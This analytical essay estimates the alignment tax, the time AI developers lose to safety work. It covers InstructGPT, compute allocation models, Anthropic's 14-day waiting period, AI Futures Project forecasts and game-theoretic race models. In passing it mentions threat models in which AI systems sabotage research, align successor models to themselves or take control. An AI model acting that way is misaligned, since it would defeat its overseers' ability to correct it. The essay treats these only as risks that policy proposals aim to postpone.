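OpenAI did sell access to plain GPT-3. But *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* describes pretrained models as difficult to wrangle because they aren't trying to help the user, and reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to raw models of similar size. In OpenAI's tests, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, about 85% of the time, and still did 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. Each month of delay therefore cost OpenAI the sales of a product that most customers liked less than InstructGPT.

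A model trained only to be helpful may be a fairer comparison. Two of the newer methods, Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment, start by training such a model. A developer using either method could note when the helpful model was ready for sale and count only the time after that as time spent making it safe.

On this basis, much of the work on InstructGPT would not count as delay. The researchers write that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that they usually follow instructions even when this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. If seven of the nine months went into making the model helpful and two into everything else, the shortfall with G = 4 would fall from 65% to 21%, which is still far above 1.8%.

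The objection is easy to overstate, because getting a model to do what its user intends is part of alignment even when it also helps sales. But this work is an alignment tax only if the developer would otherwise have skipped it.

Another baseline is the time rivals take. If they all need three months to turn a raw model into a usable one, a developer that takes five months is only two months slower.

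### When alignment makes the product better

The alignment tax can be negative if alignment makes a model more capable or useful. The forum essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* uses RLHF as its main example. RLHF made leading models less toxic and better at tasks and conversation, and the essay argues that the major developers adopted it because they needed it to compete. It quotes Anthropic's 2022 finding that alignment training improved the abilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

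For InstructGPT, we can put the benefit on the same scale as the delay. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* measures improvements by compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more pretraining compute a developer would need to get the same improvement. The smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, did better on three benchmarks than the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, so compute was proportional to size, and the paper infers a gain of more than 130.

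With G = 4, computing would take about three and a half years to grow by a factor of 130, and would grow by a factor of only 2.8 in nine months. For customers who wanted a model that followed instructions, OpenAI gained far more from alignment than it lost by waiting. This result does not extend to every use of the model, since InstructGPT showed little or no improvement over GPT-3 on other language datasets in the same study. Most of the gain also probably came from the helpfulness training, which a purely commercial developer would have wanted too.

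Readers of the essay raised this problem in the comments. One argued that RLHF trains for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and that the model would probably have been even more capable if raters had rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harmlessness. The harmlessness training would then have a positive tax, hidden by the larger benefit of the helpfulness training. Leike's possible example of such a tax is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which had stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The safeguards made some legitimate uses harder, and both rivals were more widely adopted, though he cautions that the products also differed in other ways.

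Another commenter pointed to opportunity cost. If a developer spends three months on alignment and gets a better model, but three months of other work would have improved it more, alignment has still slowed the developer down. The essay's authors replied that an alignment method may sometimes be the most efficient way to improve a particular ability. That may have been true of RLHF, but it has to be shown for each method.

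A third comment, the most relevant to races to build very powerful AI, was that alignment work could make AI systems more useful on average while the easiest safe system remains much harder to build than the easiest dangerous one. The authors accepted this. The size of that gap would determine how far behind a careful developer would fall, and we can infer little about it from the popularity of chatbots trained with RLHF.

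### Where the computing for safety comes from

Some safety work uses a lot of compute without delaying anything. A classifier that checks customers' requests for misuse runs after release, and researchers can study an old model while their colleagues train a new one. But if a developer moves chips from capability research to safety research, the next model may arrive later.

Gan models this choice for a single developer. The model covers a period in which AI advances from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. The developer divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers, and capability improves at the rate

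pace = φ × (xK)^ε

Here K is the developer's total computing and x is the share that goes to capability research. φ is the research productivity of the current AI model, which rises as the model improves, and ε determines how strongly the pace responds to computing. Gan sets ε to ½, so halving the research share reduces the pace to about 71% of what it would otherwise be at that moment. The developer starts with 50% of its computing on capability research, 5% on safety and 45% on customers. Total computing doubles every six months (G = 4), and the period lasts 18 months.

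If the developer halves its research share throughout, it finishes 4.1 months late. Without growth in computing, the delay would be 7.5 months. Growth shortens the delay because the slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

Taking computing from customers leaves the research share x unchanged, so the developer reaches every level of capability on the original date. In Gan's main example, safety's share rises from 5% to 14.8% and customers' share falls to 35.2%. Customers lose services worth about 2.1 months of what they would normally receive during the period.

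Gan also considers a case in which customers can't use more than 45% of the computing, even after the capability research is finished. The best fixed division then gives 14.3% to safety and cuts capability research to 40.7%, which delays progress by 1.17 months. Safety gets almost the same share as in the first case, where it caused no delay, so we can't tell from the compute share alone whether safety work delays progress.

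When the computing does come from capability research, the share is a fairly good guide to the burden. Near the allocation in the main example, each percentage point moved from research to safety delays completion by 0.11 months, or a little over three days. By the earlier conversion, that delay is equivalent to about 1.3% of frontier computing, slightly more than the one point moved.

Real developers may well lose less by accepting some delay than by taking more computing from customers. Anthropic's accounts show that at most 27% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. The other 73% or more went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Using those figures, Gan finds that extra computing for safety should come from capability research, because losing a percentage point there slows a developer less when it already has so much.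 But the 73% isn't all research, and the true research share could be low enough to reverse that finding.

Gan's model leaves out the delay that matters most for the argument about time, which is AI models waiting for labellers, evaluators or policy decisions. In the model, safety work takes only compute from the rest of the project, so Gan's result that safety research can grow without delaying capability holds only if the safety work stays off the critical path. The numbers also come from a scenario with assumed risks and growth rates, and Gan presents them as such.

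Safety work can also slow a developer by taking its researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If a developer moved 10% of its capability researchers and 1% of its research compute to safety, this formula implies that software progress would slow by about 6%, so a year's worth of progress would take roughly three weeks longer. Moving the staff causes nearly all of the slowdown, so the 1% compute share understates it. The formula treats all researchers as interchangeable, but the real effect would depend on who moved and whether AI systems could take over their work.

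### Which way the compute share errs

The compute share understates the burden when alignment work delays the release by longer than the break-even time given by the conversion formula. With G = 4, the break-even time is about five days for a share of 2% and 13 days for a share of 5%. Human labelling and evaluation can easily take longer than this. But the extra time puts the developer at a disadvantage only if rivals don't also spend it and the model is otherwise ready for customers.

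Compute share roughly reflects the cost of alignment when computers do nearly all of the work, on chips that would otherwise have gone to capability research, because most of what the developer gives up is then the other work those chips could have done. Automated feedback has moved some post-training closer to this case.

When safety work runs alongside something that takes longer, its share of compute overstates how much it delays the release. It can also do so when the work uses chips that were idle, or chips taken from serving customers who will accept slower service. The total burden may be smaller still if the work makes the product more attractive, as RLHF did for GPT-3.

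## How does a slower development cycle differ from a single delay?

A single delay sets a developer back by a fixed number of days. A delay in every development cycle, the time from one model generation to the next, can set it back further each time.

OpenAI's work on InstructGPT probably involved both a single delay and a slower cycle. OpenAI had to build the software and find labellers only once, which is largely why the work took nine months at first and three months later. If every new model needs those three months, and work on the next model can't proceed until they are over, they permanently lengthen the development cycle.

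### How the lag grows

Suppose a developer normally takes T days to produce a generation, and every generation is an equal amount of progress. If it stops work once for d days, it is d days behind from then on. If it stops for s days in every cycle, each generation takes T + s days, and its rate of progress falls to this fraction of the original:

T / (T + s)

After t days it has made as much progress as it would otherwise have made in tT/(T + s) days, so

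lag = t − tT/(T + s) = ts / (T + s)

If the developer adds a 14-day stop to each 60-day cycle, it progresses at 60/74, or 81%, of its old rate. After 360 days it is about 68 days behind, whereas a single six-week delay would have left it 42 days behind. The single delay sets the developer back more at first. By day 222, when the developer finishes its third slower cycle, the repeated stops also total 42 days, and after that they leave it further behind than the single delay would have.

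| Stop in each 60-day cycle | Rate of progress | Lag after 360 days |
|---|---|---|
| None, after a single six-week delay | 100% | 42 days |
| 14 days | 81% | 68 days |
| 60 days | 50% | 180 days |
| 90 days | 40% | 216 days |

The lag looks larger when measured by how late the developer reaches a given level. Six generations would normally take 360 days, but with six 14-day stops they take 444, so the sixth model is 84 days late. The 68-day figure is how far behind the developer is on day 360, when it hasn't yet finished its fifth generation.

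A fixed stop also slows development by a larger proportion as the rest of the cycle gets shorter. If AI systems helped the developer do its 60 days of work in 30, a 14-day stop would reduce its rate to 68% of the rate without a stop, instead of 81%. However fast the work became, the developer could not produce more than about 26 generations a year with a 14-day stop, or about four with a 90-day stop.

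These figures hold only if all work stops during the delay and the next generation can't start until the delay ends. Otherwise the lag is smaller. Suppose one team spends an extra 14 days checking each finished model while another team trains the next model on the original schedule. The sixth model then comes out 14 days late, the same as the first. The lag grows only if the next generation has to wait for something that the delay holds up, such as staff, chips or the previous model.

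### Anthropic's waiting period

Developers increasingly use their newest model to help build the next one, so a delay in using it can slow every later generation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to deliberately slow development in this way. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models would build their own successors without people intervening or understanding the process.

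Under the speed limit, a developer that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could increase substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version, in which for the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, the company may still use the model for safety and security work, and Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

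The simple formula overstates the cost. Anthropic's researchers can continue capability research with older models, and the rule covers only one use of the new model, so it doesn't by itself delay a release to customers.

To correct for this, let f be the speed of research with the older model as a fraction of its speed with the new one. The developer loses only part of each wait:

time lost per cycle = s(1 − f)

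If research with the older model is 90% as fast as with the new one, a 14-day wait sets research back 1.4 days. In the 60-day example, the lag after 360 days falls from 68 days to about eight. If it is only half as fast, each wait sets research back seven days and the lag is about 38 days. These speeds are invented, but the formula suggests that a waiting period delays research only a little while AI models are minor assistants, and more once each new model greatly speeds up research.

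### What the forecasting models predict

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has a more detailed model of this process. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the model's predictions for Anthropic's wait and for the longer one that Amodei recommends. The model's earlier milestone is an AI system that matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates AI research and development, and its later milestone is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

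Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, a still later milestone. The table shows how much each waiting period delays these milestones.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
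|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

A single delay would have postponed all the milestones by about the same amount. Here the delay roughly doubles between the earlier and the later of Lifland's milestones, as we would expect from a slower cycle. But it doesn't grow by a full waiting period with every generation. A 60-day wait delays even superintelligence by only about 120 days. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

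For a rough comparison of the forecast with the formula, we can assume three 60-day generations between January 2027 and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. If work stopped completely during each wait, 14-day waits would add 42 days in total and 60-day waits would add 180. Lifland estimates a delay of about 28 days for the 14-day waits and, at the lower end of his range, about 105 days for the 60-day waits. By this comparison, continuing to work with older models saves about a third to two-fifths of the time.

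Lifland's figures assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental model improvement. He calls this generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a developer could presumably still use small updates to its existing models immediately. The prediction for the 14-day wait also depends on Anthropic keeping to it throughout takeoff, the period of very rapid AI progress that the group expects. If Anthropic dropped the experiment after one model, there would be only a single delay of at most 14 days.

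The estimates are medians from wide distributions, and they depend on a forecast that has recently changed a great deal. All the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expect AI research to be fully automated at some point in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected this soonest gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They changed their minds after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If AI contributes less than that, less progress is lost during each wait, though a slower takeoff would also leave time for more waits.

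In the AI Futures Project's model, AI's judgement improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. Bodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, keeps that rate for judging whether a research result holds up in larger experiments, but lowers it to half a standard deviation for judging whether the result has real value, which is much harder to measure. This one change moves the model's date for automating nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. That 20-month difference is four times the longest delay in Lifland's estimates.

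An error in the date doesn't necessarily cause an equal error in the estimated delay, because the delay is the difference between two runs that share the same assumptions. But Bodkin's change could affect the delay too, because a developer loses less by using an older model when AI's judgement improves more slowly.

### Why six weeks can cost less than two

Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to at least January 2027 to spend more time on safety and security. The delay is at least six weeks, three times as long as the waiting period. Lifland reports that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks the model's estimate is slightly low.

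During a single delay to a training run, researchers can keep looking for better methods, and the run can use whatever they find by the time it starts. They can also keep improving existing models through post-training.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) discuss this problem in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, which examines an OpenAI proposal to limit how well new pretrained models may predict text. They think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI system that can fully automate AI research. In that case, reaching that milestone doesn't depend on the next pretraining run, and starting the run six weeks late may hardly change the date.

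Anthropic's next product may still have to wait for the run to finish. If the company can't shorten any later step, customers will get the new model six weeks late, even if dangerous capabilities are delayed by only a few days. The two-to-three-day figure is therefore a poor measure of lost sales.

Each new model could speed up work on its successor, but researchers cannot use it for that during the waiting period. A 14-day wait could plausibly matter more than postponing pretraining by six weeks, provided that researchers would otherwise have started using the model at once. If they would have spent the first five days testing it anyway, the wait adds only nine days of delay.

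### Waiting periods or caps on computing?

A cap on the share of computing used for capability research would also slow every generation of models. Researchers could use their newest model immediately but would have fewer chips for experiments and training.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would cause a one-year delay to an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of progress as AI systems improve their successors. In their example of a company with no such restrictions, capability work takes 66% of the computing. When the company slows down, this falls to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. They say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

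Gan's formula offers a rough check. If the pace of research varies with the square root of its computing, cutting its share from 66% to 15% reduces the pace to

√(15/66) ≈ 48%

Adding a 66-day stop to every 60-day cycle would have about the same effect as slowing all work to 48% of its original pace. At that pace, progress that would have taken 11 months takes 23, so a one-year delay is at least consistent with an intelligence explosion that was about 11 months away. The calculation leaves out growth in total computing, which would shorten the delay, and the loss of help from better AI models, which would lengthen it.

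Slower growth in computing can also reduce the rate of progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) looks at the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take people. In its theoretical model, halving the growth rate of computing halves the growth rate of this task length. If the length had been doubling every six months (an invented figure), it would now double every year. After two years, AI would be only where it would otherwise have been after one, and the lag would still be growing. The paper assumes that finding better algorithms depends on computing for experiments, which rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, and acknowledges that this assumption is contestable.

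In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) compare compute caps with waiting periods, which they call lags. Under a lag of X months, a developer may do AI research only with models that are X months old, or with ones no more capable than those it had X months ago. The permitted level of capability can therefore rise over time, unlike under a freeze, which they also consider and which bars the use of any model above a fixed level.

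They judge caps to be about as good as lags and freezes or slightly better, though they say they may well change their minds. Leaving political feasibility aside, they would combine a cap with a lag or freeze, because the cap slows research immediately and the lag or freeze has long-term benefits. This fits the earlier formula, since losing access to the newest model slows researchers only slightly until that model does much of the research, whereas losing most of their chips forces them to cut back at once.

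The estimated year from a 15% cap is much longer than the 3.5–5 months from a 60–90-day wait, but this doesn't show that caps are the stronger policy, because a longer wait would also add more time. In August 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that companies might use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. They expected this to slow takeoff and postpone the point at which AI systems could sabotage research or align the next model to themselves. Their alternative was to require companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing to serve customers and 25% for safety work that they publish, leaving 5% for everything else.

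Enforcing a waiting period also requires a way to check how companies use their computing power. Lifland points out that a company could otherwise do prohibited work on chips that nobody effectively monitors.

Progress may jump when either kind of restriction ends, as it may after a hold on training runs. A company that was under a cap can move its chips back to capability research, and one that was under a waiting period has a newer model ready to use. Larsen and colleagues consider this harmful overall only if the later acceleration outweighs the benefit of the time gained. The jump may never happen if the limits last or developers lift them gradually.

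### Is 14 days too short?

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that a 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, the company could no longer stop AI from taking control. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days.

He makes this calculation deliberately favourable to Anthropic. It assumes that there is no progress during the waits and that nothing builds up for later use. He also thinks six generations may be a gross overestimate, and with three the maximum would be 42 days instead of 84. The AI Futures Project's model also gives less than 84 days, because in it research continues with older models.

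Häggström accepts that Amodei recommends longer waits, but objects that Anthropic will not adopt them without guarantees that its competitors will do the same. He thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent that, whatever its rivals do. He therefore wants Anthropic to stop, and even a 90-day wait would not satisfy him.

Whether 14 days is enough depends on how much time safety research needs. According to Gould and Bostock, Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. They conclude that the current proposals would not gain that much time. Lifland agrees that the wait should be longer, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He still calls the effect of 14 days "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique.

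Because the delay is short, Anthropic also gives up less by running the experiment. If its rivals don't wait and the forecast is right, the company would reach fully automated AI research about two weeks later, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work perhaps four weeks later. That would leave most of a several-month lead intact, though a company only ten days ahead could lose first place.

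## Why might a race make time the deciding cost?

A developer can look for investors if it runs short of money and rent more chips if it runs short of those, but it can't get back three extra months spent on alignment. If a rival pulls ahead during those months, the developer may never catch up. Whether time is the deciding cost therefore depends largely on whether a developer can regain a lost lead.

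Chris Brose, president of the defence technology company Anduril, thinks a race could make time the deciding cost. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) contrasts Brose's view of AI with the Cold War, when the United States could answer a Soviet lead in missiles by building missiles faster. Better AI helps people build better AI, so a country that falls behind may then also improve more slowly.

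Kokotajlo argues that money would matter less in such a race because the first project able to build a rapidly self-improving AI could probably attract a great deal of investment, for example through nationalisation, before using the AI for anything. It could then spend that money on an expensive alignment method.

### When the date decides the outcome

In Kokotajlo's example, a project loses because it takes 100 days longer. The example comes from one of three scenarios, which differ in what helps a developer win.

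| Scenario | What happens | What mostly decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FOOM | One AI system passes a threshold, then becomes much better and cheaper very quickly | Date |
| Gradual Economic Takeover | Billions of AGI agents come to dominate the economy over several decades, and nobody holds most of the power | Cost and performance |
| Final Conflict | Powerful factions struggle for almost a decade, mainly through propaganda, alliances and "cold" warfare | Performance |

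In the gradual scenario, developers have time to get a slow method right because the world changes slowly. In the final conflict, the factions need the most capable AI advisers they can get, and a poorer faction with better strategy can overtake a richer one. A three-month delay would take up about 3% of a ten-year struggle, and a better adviser could well be worth the wait.

Kokotajlo suggests hoping for moderate time pressure, because too much would leave nobody time to align anything. With no time pressure, many designs would have time to appear, and competition over cost and performance might become so intense that it eliminates things people value.

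Lawfare, which covers national security and law, argues that AI has no finish line like the Moon landing in the space race, and that new weapons have historically given a country only a temporary advantage before others copied them. This is a good reason to doubt that an ordinary lead in AI will be permanent. It is a weaker answer to Brose, because those weapons didn't speed up the design of their successors.

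The competitors may also want different things. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers competing in other ways, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of government policy. A country that mainly wants to spread cheap AI through its factories may gain little from being first to build a new frontier model.

### A race in which safety uses up the lead

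In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race among n teams in which the first to build a powerful AI wins. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins.

We can think of c as a team's head start and s as the part of it that the team spends on precautions, although the model doesn't include calendar time.

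The winner's AI is a success with probability s and a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that all the teams have chosen the same s. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than letting another team win, so the expected gain is seε/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

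s = µ / (en)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. More teams or more enmity lower s. A high µ raises it, because capability then matters more than cutting corners.

The calculation changes when everyone knows everyone's capability. Let Δ be the leader's advantage over the second team. To overtake, the second team has to be less safe than the leader by Δ, so its own AI would succeed with probability s − Δ. If it stays behind, it can expect s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake once these are equal, which happens at

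s = Δ / e

With e = 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead. A team that is 0.3 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.3, but if it chooses a higher level, its rival will cut corners on safety and pass it.

In a third version, each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability x then chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risks. Setting µ to 2 in the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

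| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Information about the teams' capabilities raises the risk because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut precautions. Without that information, a team has to choose its precautions for the average case.

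Adding teams usually raises the risk too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only the weak teams cut corners, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be transformative, so their model provides no evidence for or against this. The teams in the model also choose only once, so they can't spend a month on safety, see what a rival does and then decide about the next month.

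### Newer models of speed against safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. In the model, when the same industry resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and both the total speed and the risk once AGI arrives increase.

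They also find that a firm's expected payoff from reaching AGI turns negative above a critical number of firms, but the firms race anyway. In a UChicago Harris account of the research (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. In this model, even a firm that would rather nobody finished the race can have reason to avoid delay.

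Giving each firm more resources always speeds up arrival, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical number of competitors. With few competitors, extra resources may make development safer, because each firm can pursue both speed and safety.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts a price on a month. Three companies develop AI through a takeoff period, and each asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger to be worth accepting. The danger is measured as cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly risk of catastrophe over the whole period. If one rule slowed all three companies, they would accept another month for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points. A company racing on its own account demands 8.3, which is made up of

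0.25 (waiting longer for its payoff) + 0.5 (ignoring the danger to its rivals) + 7.5 (worse odds of winning the market)

Nearly all of the disadvantage of taking longer comes from competition. In Gan's main scenario, the racing companies get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the period takes 69 months and the chance is 6%. With only two companies racing, it takes about 28 months.

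Even so, a company that arrives late in Gan's model can still win the market. A one-year head start over two equal rivals raises a company's chance of winning from 33% to 55%. By the same formula, arriving three months after both rivals lowers it to about 29%. Gan chose the sensitivity to dates so that companies would race at the assumed speed, so these numbers show how much timing would have to matter to justify such a race and are not estimates from real markets.

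The value of speed also depends on how predictable the technology is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries, where a country that races gives up some safety to gain an advantage over one that pauses. Suppose they start level and the racer gives up 0.15 of its safety, as the paper assumes. If the uncertainty parameter is also 0.15, the racer's chance of winning rises from 50% to 73%. If it is 1, the chance rises to only 54%. (I.e. when luck decides most of the outcome, rushing buys little.)

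Could a leader safely stop for a while? In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms adjust their speed continuously while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it ends both firms' profits. Starting level at the threshold, the firms do at least as well by keeping to it together as by racing together if

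hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms advance. If g is 0.8 and α − β is 0.5 a year (both invented), a hazard of 10% a year is enough.

That condition alone doesn't guarantee restraint. When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint are possible, and the result may depend on what each firm expects of the other. When the hazard is high, restraint is the only equilibrium. Even under restraint, a firm that is behind keeps racing, while the leader may pause until safety or its rival catches up. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. This is nearly the opposite of the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where secrecy made the race safer. The results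 may differ because firms in the newer model can watch each other and respond.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also provides a little evidence about how people behave in such games. It analysed choices by 338 participants, who played in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but raised the chance of a setback if they won or tied.

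The researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, but found no significant difference. In a later exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. They also tended to be less careful when behind, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The experiment is weak evidence about companies with safety teams and lawyers, but it fits the idea that a rival's position can matter more than the risk.

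*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too, and that people overestimate the benefits of winning. It therefore disputes the usual conclusion that each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If the paper is right, a developer that refuses to delay may help create the pressure that makes delay a disadvantage.

### How long are the leads?

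To judge a delay, we can divide it by the developer's lead:

share of lead used = delay / lead

Published estimates of leads vary with what they compare. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before the release of an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) a publicly available closed model had first matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Several earlier flagship releases were two to six months behind.

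By 3 December, Kimi's gap had grown to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that the measured gap jumps around even if the underlying work is going smoothly, because developers release models at intervals. The essay instead compares trends fitted to each side's scores.

Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

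Other estimates of the American lead are similar. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, puts it at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang says six to nine months. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the best American and Chinese models are only 2.7% apart in Stanford's AI Index. A gap that small does not necessarily mean a short lead, because converting it into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising.

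The same problem affects Epoch's index, on which the four-month gap to open-weight models corresponds to 8 points. At the longer-run trend Epoch AI reports, 14 points a year since September 2024, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. The frontier has probably moved faster than that trend recently, so each point now represents less time.

Between the top developers, the lead can be much shorter. In Epoch's data, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the highest score on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 passed it 16 days later. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so it isn't even certain that the order changed. Here is how much of several leads a delay would use up:

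| Delay | 16-day lead | 64-day lead | Four-month lead | Seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 88% | 22% | 11% | 7% |
| 30 days | 188% | 47% | 25% | 14% |
| 90 days | 563% | 141% | 74% | 42% |

Whether a three-month delay is ruinous or tolerable depends on who the rival is. The delay might leave an American developer ahead of Chinese companies but behind another American company.

These leads come from public release dates, so they already include whatever time the leaders spent on alignment and testing. A developer that spent three months aligning its last model and still came out four months ahead may be able to spend three months again and keep its lead. Only a delay longer than the usual one would reduce the lead. Raschka also points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

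### What a day is worth to a company

A late launch costs sales even if nobody ever wins a decisive advantage. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), or about $185 million a day. But customers go on paying for existing models while they wait for a new one, so the loss is

lost revenue = days late × daily revenue × share that depends on the new model

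Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 47% higher than the previous quarter's, so roughly 32% of it was new. If a single new model had produced all of that growth, releasing it 30 days late would have cost about $1.8 billion in sales. If the model had accounted for 5% of revenue, the delay would have cost about $280 million in sales. The lost profit would have been smaller because the company would also have had fewer requests to serve.

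How long the loss lasts depends on how readily customers switch. If they switch easily, a late developer loses them quickly but can win them back when its model comes out. If they tend to stay with one supplier, few will leave during a short delay, but those who do may be gone for years. In that case, a delay does the most harm when many customers are choosing their first supplier.

We have some evidence that customers can switch, but less on how fast they do. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open-weight models such as Kimi K3 can now do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic to more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for customers, handles over 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. We can't tell from these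 totals how many customers left a closed model, since much of the use could be new.

Mozilla reports that the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price. Many customers may accept a model that is a few months behind for that discount, and a slightly late release matters less to them than a high price.

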